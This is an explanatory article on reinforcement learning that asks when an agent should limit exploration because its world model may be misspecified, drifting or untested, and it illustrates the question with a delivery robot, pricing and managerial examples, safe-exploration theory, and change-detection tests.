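# When an agent should stop exploring because its world model may be wrong

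## Exploration, exploitation and how a world model can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents, such as robots or programs, that learn how to act from the rewards their actions bring. An agent has to divide its time between exploitation, which means taking the action that looks best on present knowledge, and exploration, which means taking a different action for what the agent may learn or gain from it later. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward for each action, and use it to plan. They use the same model to estimate what they might lose or gain by trying something new, and that estimate can be no better than the model. When the model may be wrong, it is unclear how much the agent should explore, or whether it should stop exploring for a while.

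### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot carries one parcel each working day from a depot to a clinic. It knows a path along the canal that takes 20 minutes every time. There is also a lane through the market that it has never used.

Murphy (2024) defines the field's terms for such problems in *Reinforcement Learning*. The state is the situation the agent is in (here, where the robot stands and what day it is). An action is a choice available in that state, such as taking the canal or the lane. The reward is a number that scores the result. In this example it is 40 points minus the minutes the trip takes, so the canal earns 20. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and its value is the total reward it earns on average from a given state onwards. The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, say 100 deliveries. When nobody knows that number in advance,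 researchers usually use a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy in a stated class. If the lane would in fact earn 24 points on average and the robot keeps to the canal for all 100 days, its regret against the best fixed route is 400 points.

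*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how the environment will respond to its actions. It defines planning as any computation that uses a model to produce or improve a policy. The robot's model might predict that the lane takes 12 minutes when it is clear and 32 when market stalls crowd it, and that the stalls crowd it on a fraction p of days. With p = 0.2, the lane earns 0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 8 = 24 points on average. That is more than 20, so the planner picks the lane without the robot having to move.

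On a longer journey the planner works back from the goal. The value of each junction is the best, over the actions open there, of the predicted reward plus the value of the place the action leads to:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here R is the expected reward, p(s′ | s, a) is the model's probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all s′. Planning this way can greatly reduce the real experience an agent needs. Sutton and Barto describe an agent, Dyna-Q, that learns a model of a small maze of 47 squares and practises on it between real moves. Without simulated moves, it needed about 25 trips from start to goal to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated moves for every real one it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed three.

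### What a trial costs and what it may bring

Suppose the robot's designers have narrowed p to two values, so that stalls crowd the lane on either 20% or 70% of days. The lane earns 24 points on average in the first case and 14 in the second. The designers give the first case a one in five chance. The robot can learn which case holds in a single trip by counting the stall pitches painted on the ground.

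The expected reward of that trip is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 14 = 16 points, 4 fewer than the canal. But there is a one in five chance that every later delivery will earn 4 points more, an expected gain of 0.8 points for each remaining day. A trial is therefore worth making if more than five days remain after it. On the first of 100 days, its expected net gain is 99 × 0.8 − 4, or about 75 points. On the last day, it has an expected loss of 4 points. Dimitrakakis, in *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds*, derives bounds on the value of an action that explicitly link the need to explore to the horizon and uncertainty.

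The same reasoning gives an exact solution in principle. The agent treats its beliefs about the unknown parameters as part of the state and plans over the combined state, which determines how much it should explore. Murphy notes that this is intractable for most problems, so practical agents use shortcuts. An optimistic agent, usually one using upper confidence bounds, adds a bonus to each action's estimated reward and takes the action with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the action is tried more often (c/√N after N trials, for some constant c). An agent using Thompson sampling draws one candidate world at random, according to its probability given the data, and takes the action that would be best in that world. An agent using random exploration takes the best-looking action most of the time and, with a small probability ε, any action at all.

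Optimism sends the robot down the lane on the first day, because it has no trials there and the bonus is at its largest. Thompson sampling sends it there with probability one in five each morning until it has gone once. Random exploration with ε = 0.1 sends it there on about one day in twenty, and continues to do so after the lane has turned out to be bad, unless the designers shrink ε over time. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classes random exploration as undirected because it uses no knowledge specific to exploration, while directed methods seek out what the agent has seldom visited or would learn most from. In *On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2017) argue that sampling can learn from far less data than computationally tractable optimistic methods. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*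 (2017) extends Thompson sampling to long sequences of actions, with a fresh random draw before each episode.

### Unknown parameters, misspecification and drift

Sutton and Barto give three reasons why a model may be incorrect: the agent has seen only a few samples of a random environment, the learned function has generalised imperfectly, or the environment has changed and the agent has not yet observed the change. These roughly match three kinds of doubt, and more data affects each kind very differently.

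The first case is an unknown parameter. Suppose the robot's model allows p, the probability that stalls crowd the lane on a given day, to be any number between 0 and 1, and that the stalls really do crowd it at random, independently each day, on 20% of days. The model then has the right form, and only the value of p is missing. Each trip down the lane gives some evidence about p. The standard error of the estimate is 0.08 after 25 trips and 0.02 after 400, and it keeps shrinking with more trips. The lane beats the canal whenever p is below 0.4, so the robot can safely choose a route without a very precise estimate.

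Suppose instead that the stalls come only on Wednesdays. The robot works a five-day week, so it will still find the lane crowded on 20% of its trips, and its estimate of p will settle at 0.2. But no value of p describes this market. The model is misspecified, which means that no setting of its parameters matches the real world. The best plan under the model is to take the lane every day, for an average of 24 points. A robot that took the canal on Wednesdays would average 26.4. More data will not close that gap of 2.4 points a day, because it only makes the estimate of p more precise. The model will appear more certain while its error stays the same. A model that included the day of the week would help.

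The robot's regret depends on which policies it is compared with. It has no regret relative to the best policy that uses the same route every day, but its regret relative to the best policy that can choose routes by the calendar grows by 12 points a week for as long as it runs.

Drift means that the world has changed since the agent learned its model. Suppose the robot has recorded 100 trips down the lane, 20 of them crowded, and the council then licenses more stalls, which raises the crowding rate to 70%. The lane now earns an average of 14 points per delivery, while the canal still earns 20. If the robot estimates p from its whole record, the old trips, though accurate when recorded, hold the estimate down. On average, it takes about 67 more deliveries before the estimate passes 0.4 and the robot switches to the canal. By then it has lost about 400 points.

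A robot that used only its last 30 trips would change route after about 12 deliveries. Its estimates would be less precise when conditions are stable, because an estimate from 30 trips has a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.04 for one from 100 trips. No window length is right for every rate of change. Theorists therefore measure an agent in a changing world by its dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy at each moment. Murphy points out that bounds on dynamic regret need an assumption about how often and how far the world changes.

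Real systems mix these kinds of doubt. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses an operator, such as a retailer, that plans with a simulator fitted to historical sales. An unrecorded variable like customer demand drives the outcomes, and the simulator contains only that variable's historical average. The simulator is exact while demand keeps its old distribution. Once demand shifts, the drift makes the simulator misspecified, because its tables do not vary with time and so cannot represent the shift.

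### Visible and hidden errors

In all these cases the robot was walking down the lane and recording what happened. Once it goes back to the canal, it stops learning about the lane, because its data are on-policy, meaning they include only the outcomes of actions its current policy takes. If the council then withdraws the extra licences and the lane clears, the robot will keep recording 20-minute canal trips, as predicted. Without new data from the lane, its estimate of p will stay at about 0.4. A wrong estimate that the agent's own behaviour preserves in this way is called lock-in.

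Parikh and colleagues give a retail version of the problem. If a store keeps placing its usual orders and sells out, the retailer learns that everything on the shelf sold, but not whether a larger order would also have sold. If stock is left over at closing time, the retailer has seen all of that day's demand and can work out what a larger or smaller order would have sold. On-policy data can therefore reveal something about an untried action, but only if the retailer has a correct account of how that action is connected to the one taken.

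Where there is neither data nor such a connection, anything the model contains about an untried action is an assumption that somebody built in. In the worksheets from *Planning, Learning and Acting* (Mahmood, 2020), a university lecture on Dyna-Q, the model returns nothing for an action that the agent has never taken. In the early Dyna experiments that Sutton reported in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the model predicted that an untried action would earn no reward and leave the agent in the same state. The refitted model that Parikh and colleagues analyse keeps the simulator's original figure for an untried action. An agent could plan with any of these models for a long time without learning whether the assumption was right.

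Errors in a world model can be visible or hidden. A visible error concerns something the current policy does, and it produces contradiction signals, which are measured disagreements between the model's predictions and the agent's observations. A hidden error concerns actions the current policy never takes or states it never visits.

Two of Sutton's maze experiments show the difference. In one, the agents had 1,000 steps to learn a short path to the goal before Sutton blocked it and opened a longer path elsewhere. The model still predicted a way through, so the agents walked into the barrier, and the two Dyna-Q versions reliably found the new path after about 800 steps. In the other, the agents learned a long path for 3,000 steps before Sutton opened a shortcut and left the long path as it was. Every prediction about the long path remained true, and two of the three agents never found the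 shortcut. Sutton and Barto observe that more planning made the discovery less likely, since the model contained no shortcut. The agent that did find it received a bonus for actions it had not tried for a long time. The bonus slightly lowered its rate of reward during the first 3,000 steps, when there was nothing new to find.

Errors of optimism therefore tend to correct themselves, because a planner heads for whatever the model overrates and finds out. Errors of pessimism keep the agent away from the evidence. (A blocked path cost Sutton's agents only time, and finding out can cost a good deal more than that elsewhere.)

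Examples like the shortcut lead to the usual advice to keep exploring. Machado, in course slides at the University of Alberta, lists a random environment, function approximation and a changing world as sources of model error, and concludes that an agent must explore constantly to refine what it has learned. The theory behind this advice depends on certain conditions. Murphy states that an agent that alternates between improving its model and planning with it will reach the best policy if the model is powerful enough and the exploration wide enough. Parikh and colleagues note that Bayesian methods for acting while learning assume a correct model class. They also recall that free evidence never has negative expected value for a coherent Bayesian, but that this result fails when the beliefs are misspecified.

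The robot's calculation depended on the same condition, because the one chance in five, the 24 points and the 14 points all came from the model. If the lane ends in steps that the robot cannot climb, which neither candidate world includes, the trial's estimated value of 75 points has no bearing on what will happen. The shortcuts do not detect that the model has the wrong form either, because an optimistic bonus reflects how few trials the agent has made and Thompson sampling draws only from worlds that the model can describe.

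The advice to explore when uncertain assumes that the agent's model is uncertain but not wrong. What should an agent do about exploration once it has evidence that its model is wrong?

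## Why exploring on a distrusted model is risky

A model becomes a distrusted model when the evidence against it, or the lack of evidence for it, passes a threshold that its designers have set. The agent can still explore at that point, and the argument against doing so has four premises:

- Exploratory actions lie where the agent has little data, so the model's errors tend to be larger there.
- A planner tends to select the actions that its model overrates.
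- The agent estimates what a trial is worth with the same model that is in doubt.
- Some mistakes are permanent.

Not all of these hold in every setting, and the case for a halt is weaker where some of them fail.

### Model error where data are scarce

The simplest world model is a table of counts. If the robot has gone down a street 50 times and met a queue on 10 of them, the table gives a queue a probability of 0.2. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, work out how far such a table can be from the truth. They measure the error by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the true and the predicted probability of any event, and which runs from 0 to 1. In a world with D states and m combinations of state and action, after n trials of each combination, the distance is at most

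√[ (D ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / 2n ]

for all the combinations at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For 16 states and four actions, at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.03 after 10,000 trials of each combination, 0.31 after 100 and 0.99 after 10. Typical errors are smaller than this guarantee allows, but they also shrink with the square root of the number of trials. For an action that the agent has never tried, the table guarantees nothing.

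Errors in predicting one step add up when the agent plans many steps ahead. Suppose that the model misplaces a share ε_p of the probability at some step. The mistake can cost at most ε_p times whatever the agent could still have earned afterwards, which is the number of steps left times R, the largest reward per step. Adding this up over all the steps, together with an error of up to ε_r in each predicted reward, gives the bound that Zhu and colleagues use for the value of an action taken at step t of H and followed by a fixed policy:

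b = (H − t) ε_r + ½ (H − t)(H − t − 1) R ε_p

For a plan of 20 steps with R = 1, t = 0 and no error in the rewards, the bound is 190 ε_p. A one-step error of 0.01 can distort the plan's value by up to 1.9 points. At an error of 0.2, the bound is 38 points, more than the 20 points the agent could earn, so it gives no guarantee about the model's estimate of the plan's value.

When the errors are small, this bound is close to their actual size. Zhu and colleagues show this with a world that gives 1 point at every step after the first, and a model that wrongly includes a probability ε_p, at each step, of falling into a state that gives no points from then on. Over 20 steps, the world gives 19 points, while the model predicts 17.2 if ε_p is 0.01 and 3.9 if it is 0.2. If the world and the model are swapped and ε_p is 0.2, the model predicts 19 points for a plan that would earn 3.9.

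Neural networks have no table of counts, and they extrapolate where they lack data. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) defines the knowledge boundary as the edge of the region where a model's predictions are reliable. The paper estimates this boundary by training five small predictors and measuring how much they disagree. On all four of its benchmarks, the disagreement grew as imagined sequences of events ran further from their starting point.

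This premise's weak point is that a large error need not lead to a bad decision. Zhu and colleagues prove that a model can have the largest possible total variation error and still predict the value of every policy exactly, for example if it is wrong only about the colour of the market stalls. They also prove that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two actions, but only when the two are nearly tied, so the wrong choice loses little value. Scarce data need not mean a large error either. The retailer with stock left over at closing time could work out the sales from an order it had never placed, because it knew how orders and sales are connected. But this works only if the model has the right structure, and contradictions often put the structure itself in doubt.

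### Planners select what the model overrates

Suppose an agent has ten untried actions that are equally good, and its model misjudges the value of each by an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 1. The model is right on average about any given action, but the planner takes the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. The mean of the largest of ten such errors is 1.54, so the chosen action looks, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is.

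Uneven errors make this worse, because the planner favours unfamiliar actions, whose errors are larger. If nine of the ten actions are familiar, with errors of about 0.1, and the tenth has an error of about 1, the planner chooses the tenth about 44% of the time, compared with 10% if every action were equally likely to be chosen. When it chooses the tenth, it overestimates that action's value by about 0.9 points.

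Zhu and colleagues saw the effect in language-model agents that use software tools. When an agent proposed a tool call, a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. When an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B always accepted the revision, its success rate on BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark, fell from 69% to 23%. On two other benchmarks, the same rule raised the success rate from 65% to 67% and from 56% to 63%.

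*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one earns more in the real world and the other earns more according to the model. The main theorem concerns an agent that can choose among a policy and all slight variations of it, made by adjusting the probabilities of its actions. For such an agent, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value.

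At each policy, the proof compares the direction of change that raises the real value fastest with the direction that raises the model's estimate fastest. If the two directions differ at any policy, some change there improves the estimate but makes the real result worse. If they agree at every policy, the model ranks every pair of policies correctly. The theorem still holds when the agent considers only near-optimal policies, so better planning does not avoid the problem.

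This is a result about existence. It leaves open whether the planner will ever compare the two policies, and whether the difference between them matters. The paper therefore adds a tolerance ε and asks when the model and the world can both favour different policies by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a largest one-step error of δ, they cannot do so as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

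½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With a tolerance of 1 point, an agent can safely plan 11 steps ahead if δ is 0.01, and about 3 if δ is 0.2. The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions. It gives no general answer for an agent that chooses from a short list of fixed policies, as the robot does with its two routes.

A more practical objection is that an agent discovers an action is overrated as soon as it tries it, as Sutton's agents did when they walked into the barrier. Suppose the ten untried actions are all really half a point worse than a fallback, the behaviour the agent returns to when it distrusts its model. About three of the ten will look better than the fallback. If one trial reveals an action's true value, the agent will try those three, lose about 1.5 points in all, and go back to the fallback. That loss is small when every trial is short and the agent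 can return from it.

### Estimating the value of a trial with a wrong model

The robot's estimate that one trip down the lane would gain it about 75 points came from its model. If the model is right, information is always worth having when it costs nothing. David Blackwell and I. J. Good each proved versions of this result for a coherent Bayesian, meaning an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In symbols, for evidence x and actions a,

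E_x [ max over a of E(r_a | x) ] ≥ max over a of E(r_a)

The inequality holds because the agent can always ignore the evidence and do what it would have done anyway. Without more information, the robot takes the canal and earns 20 points. If somebody sends it a free photograph of the pitches painted on the lane, its expected score rises to 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 20 = 20.8.

Both sides of the inequality are averages over the agent's own beliefs about what it may see. Suppose the council has begun to license stalls that need no painted pitch. The photograph is free and accurately shows few pitches, but stalls crowd the lane on 70% of days. After seeing the photograph, the robot switches to the lane and earns 14 points a day instead of 20. It never switches back, because its model treats the pitch count as conclusive and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

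Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, show how an agent can make its own beliefs worse by learning. Their agent overestimates its ability and never revises that estimate. It uses Bayes' rule correctly to learn about everything else. One of their cases is a manager whose output depends on the manager's own ability, on the quality of the team and on how well the amount of delegation suits the team:

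output = ability + team quality − loss from unsuitable delegation

Suppose a manager's true ability and their team's true quality are both 0, and the loss is half the distance between the amount they delegate and the team's quality. The manager is certain that their ability is 1. They start with the correct belief about the team and delegate the right amount, but they expect an output of 1 and get 0. Because they are certain of their own ability, they conclude that the team's quality is −0.67. They delegate less to match, and the output drops to −0.33, so they lower their estimate of the team to −1.11. The process ends with a belief of −2 and an output of −1. The manager now expects exactly that output, so nothing prompts them to question their beliefs.

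If the manager had been unable to change the amount of delegation, the belief would have stopped at −0.67 and output would have stayed at 0. Being able to act on what they learned made both worse, and Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the starting point is not too far from the best action. They also prove that underconfidence does much less harm. For example, a manager who is certain that their ability is −1 ends with a belief of 0.67 and an output of −0.33. Planning ahead does not remove the problem. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) proves that more overconfidence also lowers a forward-looking agent's effort in equilibrium.

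An agent that explores by Thompson sampling can also make such errors. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) fully classifies the case of two actions and two candidate models, both of which may be wrong. When the two models imply different best actions, the outcome depends on which model fits the data from each action better.

Dai and colleagues apply their analysis to a firm that sets prices while it learns about demand. Suppose the firm believes that sales fall by 1 unit for each unit of price, and that sales at a price of zero would be either 12 or 8. The best price is 6 under the first model and 4 under the second. In reality, sales are 12.5 − 1.5 × price, plus noise. At a price of 6, the firm sells 3.5 units on average. This is closer to the low-demand model's prediction of 2 than to the high-demand model's 6, so the firm moves towards a price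 of 4. But at 4 it sells 6.5 units on average, which is closer to the high-demand model's 8 than to the low-demand model's 4, so it moves back towards 6. Dai and colleagues call this the self-defeating case and prove that the firm's beliefs never settle, however much data it gathers. With these numbers, it charges each price half the time. A price of 4 brings in 26 per period on average and a price of 6 only 21, so for as long as it trades, the firm earns an average of 2.5 less per period than if it always charged 4.

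If real sales are instead 7.5 − 0.5 × price, the firm sells 4.5 units at a price of 6, which is closer to the high-demand prediction, and 5.5 units at a price of 4, which is closer to the low-demand one. Each price produces evidence for the model that led the firm to choose it. In this self-confirming case, the firm locks in to one price for good even though it began by exploring, and early luck helps decide which price. If it settles on 4, it earns 22 per period instead of the 27 it would earn at 6.

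Exploring with a wrong model does not always go badly. In the remaining case, one model fits better whichever action the firm takes, and Thompson sampling does well if that model also implies the right action. With many candidate models, the conditions for beliefs to keep moving among all of them forever are stricter, and Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one model or a few.

The example shows that a wrong model can call for too much exploration in one market and too little in another, which counts against using these results to argue for a halt. In the self-confirming case, the firm loses money because it stops trying the other price, so a rule that forbade exploration would have the same effect.

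All of these failures depend on a belief that the agent cannot revise, such as the manager's certainty about their own ability or the firm's about how sales respond to price. *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2022) tested how far this is true of people. The study gave 171 participants, mostly students, an IQ test, then asked each to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10 in four attempts. The feedback depended on the accuracy of the guess and on the participant's rank in the IQ test. Overconfident participants moved further from the hidden number over the four attempts. Participants in a control condition, where the feedback did not depend on their guesses, did not show the same effect.

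But the drift was smaller than the theory predicts, because some participants changed their minds about their own ability. The share with accurate beliefs about their rank rose from 7.6% before the task to 25% after it. When the feedback depended on a stranger's test result, overconfident participants were more willing to revise their estimate of that result, and the drift was much weaker. An agent that can revise every part of its model is therefore in less danger from its own experiments. Most learning agents can revise their parameters but not the form of the model, which makes them more like the manager.

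### Permanent mistakes

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes an ergodic environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

An asymptotically optimal agent is one whose policy, in every environment that a computer could simulate, approaches the best value available from the agent's present position. This standard is modest, because an agent that has fallen into a trap still meets it if it does as well as possible from inside the trap.

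Their theorem is that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or such an agent permanently loses any real opportunity to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven Assumption.

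The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the agent has taken some dangerous action 1,000 times and then stopped. Some possible environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after the 1,001st attempt. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts. If each attempt carries at least a 0.1% chance of destruction, the chance of surviving 5,000 of them is under 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero with further attempts. The agent could stop only if it already received nearly the highest possible reward, and the No Heaven Assumption rules that out.

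A Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward need not meet this standard. Cohen and colleagues give an example of one that sensibly stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once early on raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If an attempt at step 100 fails, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the certain 0.5.

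The theorem shows that, where permanent harm remains possible, a guarantee of eventually finding the best policy conflicts with staying safe. It does not show that a few trials are fatal. It applies to agents that must do well in every computable environment and therefore explore forever, and few real systems have to meet that requirement. A delivery robot that may use only the streets on an approved list is outside its scope. Incapacitation can also be harmless, and Cohen and colleagues note that a chess program that has no way to destroy itself has lost nothing.

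To explore safely, an agent needs to know which mistakes are permanent. One approach, which Cohen and colleagues mention in their survey of the field, is to take only actions from which the agent can probably return. But the agent uses its model to estimate the probability of returning, so the estimate may be wrong if the model is. A robot whose model leaves out the steps at the end of a lane will rate the lane as safe to try, and after a fall it may not be able to collect any more data.

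Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, who may be a person or an existing system with a good safety record. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. The chance of a handover depends on how much the agent expects its beliefs to change after watching the mentor for a while. Since the agent starts with a finite amount to learn, this chance falls to zero over time. They prove that, in the limit, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor, and it may do better.

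Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid with walls, dispensers that gave 1 point three times out of four, and traps that took away 30 points on every step from then on. Each square had a one in five chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor, Thompson sampling and two other asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three agents explored until they fell into traps.

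The test was easy for the idea to pass because the mentor had perfect knowledge of the danger. The guarantee also covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself while exploiting if its model generalises badly and a fatal action looks best.

### Exploration as the way to find errors

The main objection to the whole argument is that an agent that stops exploring may never discover what is wrong with its model. Zhu and colleagues prove a strong version of this. In their example, an agent has three actions, and its model predicts that all of them lead to a state with no reward. The agent's planner compares only the first two, finds them equal and takes the first, which does give no reward. In reality, the third action always leads to a reward, and the second leads to it with a probability the agent doesn't know. If that probability is high, the agent's loss comes from the model,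 because a correct model would have led the planner to the second action. If it is zero, the loss comes from the planner, which never considered the third.

If an agent's model is wrong only about an action it hasn't tried, its record looks the same as if the model were right, so the record never contradicts the model, however long the agent runs. In an experiment with 400 pairs of worlds that differed only in one untried action, diagnoses from the passive record were right 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. Diagnoses that used data from trials targeting that action were right every time.

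Radji and Maillard (2025), in *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, approach the same problem by searching for "confusing" models, which make almost the same predictions as the learned model about the current best policy but imply that a different policy is better. An agent cannot tell a confusing model from its learned one by following its current policy. According to theory, it must gather enough evidence against confusing models to keep its regret from growing in proportion to time.

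One study trained a neural world model of a small maze on 50,000 randomly collected moves, then searched for confusing rival models. The rivals it found kept most of the maze unchanged but let the agent pass through a wall where a shortcut would be useful. The search took 165 steps for a model early in training and 1,506 for the fully trained one. The study used one small maze and one type of network, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models. Still, the hardest errors to notice were the ones that would change the agent's route.

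Exploration can correct a model only if it brings back useful data, and a bad model can prevent that. Liu and colleagues describe a cycle in which the model sends the agent either to places the model already predicts well or to implausible ones far beyond its knowledge boundary, and neither yields data that would improve the model. The policy then trains on a mixture of accurate and faulty predictions and gets worse, so it collects less varied data for the next round of training.

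They let the agent keep exploring and give it a bonus for visiting states where its five predictors disagree, but they discard imagined sequences in which the disagreement is unusually high for too many steps. In CARLA, a driving simulator, the agent covered 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3, which they built on. The bonus and the filter each improved the results on their own. This is good evidence that an agent can explore usefully with an imperfect model if it keeps track of where the model is weak. However, its crash intensity was about 25% higher than DreamerV3's, though similar per metre driven, and crashes in a simulator only lower the agent's score.

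However, disagreement among predictors may not reveal an error they all share. If all five have the same wrong form, they can agree on the same wrong answer, and the bonus for exploring there disappears. Similarly, the robot's estimate of how often stalls crowd the lane became more precise even though it didn't account for the stalls coming only on Wednesdays.

So the objection shows that an agent shouldn't be permanently banned from trying anything new, but it gives less support to exploration directed by the distrusted model. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the trials that settled the question tested a specific untried action, and Mentee's exploration relies on a mentor's judgement of what is dangerous. Such trials have drawbacks even when the agent's model turns out to be right.

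When trials are short and reversible, the argument against exploring is much weaker. Cohen and colleagues' result about destruction does not apply, because no mistake is permanent. The model's errors are still larger for untried actions, and the planner still selects the overrated ones, but each mistake wastes only one short trial. A one-step error of 0.2 can distort the predicted value of a two-step trial by at most 0.2 points, compared with up to 15 points for the 20-step plan.

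An agent that values information using a wrong model can still misjudge what that information is worth. The firm in the pricing example could change its price at any time at no cost, yet on average it lost money in every period. The results of its trials kept contradicting both of its models, but it kept choosing between them because it had never considered that sales might respond to price in some other way.

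## Signs that a world model is wrong, and what they cannot show

The firm in the pricing example had no rule for noticing that neither of its demand models fitted. An agent that should stop exploring once its model has failed needs a way to detect the failure. One surprising event or many small discrepancies added together can produce a contradiction signal (a measured mismatch between prediction and observation). When the agent distrusts its model because it lacks data, nothing has contradicted the model, so the agent needs another way to measure how much data it lacks.

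### One failed prediction

A single failure counts more against a model that made it less probable. If the robot's model gives a 35-minute canal trip a probability of zero, one such trip proves the model wrong. If the model is a program with fixed rules, the agent can replay its record through the program and look for a mismatch. But if the model predicts a clear lane with a probability of 0.9, the robot should expect a crowded lane one morning in ten, so a single crowded morning is little evidence against the model.

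Many learned models predict quantities such as speeds and angles, and their predictions are always slightly off. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) therefore tracks the size of the error. Its monitor runs alongside robot controllers trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a neural world model and trains a policy on sequences the model generates. At every step, the world model predicts the next 16 steps. After those steps, the monitor averages the absolute differences between predictions and measurements. An average above a chosen threshold can trigger an emergency stop.

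They tried it on a simulated walking figure and increased gravity by 50% after 500 steps. The figure dropped to its knees, and the error rose with each later fall. In a simulated arm that carries a ball, they tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint. The average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0, and the largest discrepancy was in the elbow's rotation. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick while it was flying round a square. The error peaked at the blow and fell back once the quadcopter had regained its balance.

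These are single demonstrations, without rates of missed or false alarms. Domberg and Schildbach could not distinguish some of the changes they made from noise in the average error, although individual measurements often revealed them. A change to the whole environment tended to cause small errors in many variables, while a broken part caused large errors in a few, so an average can hide either. A prediction error can also occur when the model is still good, since the model of flight was as good after the broomstick's blow as before it. Domberg and Schildbach caution that a prediction error shows a deviation but not what caused it or how dangerous it is.

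### Evidence added up over many predictions

When a single failure proves little, the agent can combine evidence from many attempts. Suppose a model predicts that an action succeeds 90% of the time, but the true rate is 60%. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the observed results are under the two rates. Each success adds ln(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 to a running total, and each failure adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln(1000), or 6.9, at which point the results are 1,000 times more probable under the 60% rate. If the model is right, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most one in 1,000.

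With a true rate of 60%, the total grows by 0.6 × (−0.41) + 0.4 × 1.39 = 0.31 per observation on average, so the alarm takes about 22 observations. The delay grows quickly as the true rate gets closer to the prediction:

| True success rate | Average evidence per observation | Observations needed | Failures beyond those predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.311 | 22 | 7 |
| 70% | 0.154 | 45 | 9 |
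| 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 16 |
| 85% | 0.012 | 565 | 28 |

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the number of observations detectors of this type need grows with the noise divided by the square of the shift. The shift from 90% to 85% is a sixth of the shift from 90% to 60%, so it would take 36 times as many observations to detect if the noise were equal. The noise is lower near 90%, which reduces the factor to about 25. The last column shows that, before the alarm, an agent loses more in total to a small error than to a large one.

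These delays are a best case because they assume the designers built the test for the true rate, which nobody knows in advance. If they build it for a rate of 60% and the true rate is 85%, the total falls by 0.14 per observation on average, and the test will probably never raise an alarm. With this design, any true rate above about 77% lowers the total on average, which counts in the model's favour.

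A good record also slows the test. If the action succeeds 90% of the time for 100 trials and then drops to 60%, the running total stands at about −23 when the change comes. The agent then needs about 95 further observations instead of 22. Gerogiannis and colleagues use a generalised likelihood-ratio test, which needs neither the date of the change nor the new rate. It splits the record of n results at every possible point k and computes

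k · kl(m₁, m) + (n − k) · kl(m₂, m)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average results before and after the split, m is the average of the whole record, and kl is the evidence per observation, calculated as in the table. The test raises an alarm if the value for any split exceeds a threshold. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a threshold of ln(n^1.5/δ), where δ sets the chance of a false alarm. With δ = 0.001, a drop from 90% to 60% takes roughly 165 observations to detect after a record of 100, and roughly 60 after a record of 1,000. A longer record helps because the test also has to estimate the old rate.

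A test can also count the wrong thing. The robot whose stalls come only on Wednesdays has the right overall rate of crowding, 20%, so a test of that rate will probably never raise an alarm. A separate test for each weekday would find the error quickly, but only if the designers thought to test by weekday. Each crowded Wednesday adds ln(1/0.2) = 1.6 to the evidence for "always crowded on Wednesdays". With five tests running, the robot can raise the threshold to ln(5000), or 8.5, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at one in 1,000. The Wednesday test would reach that threshold after six Wednesdays.

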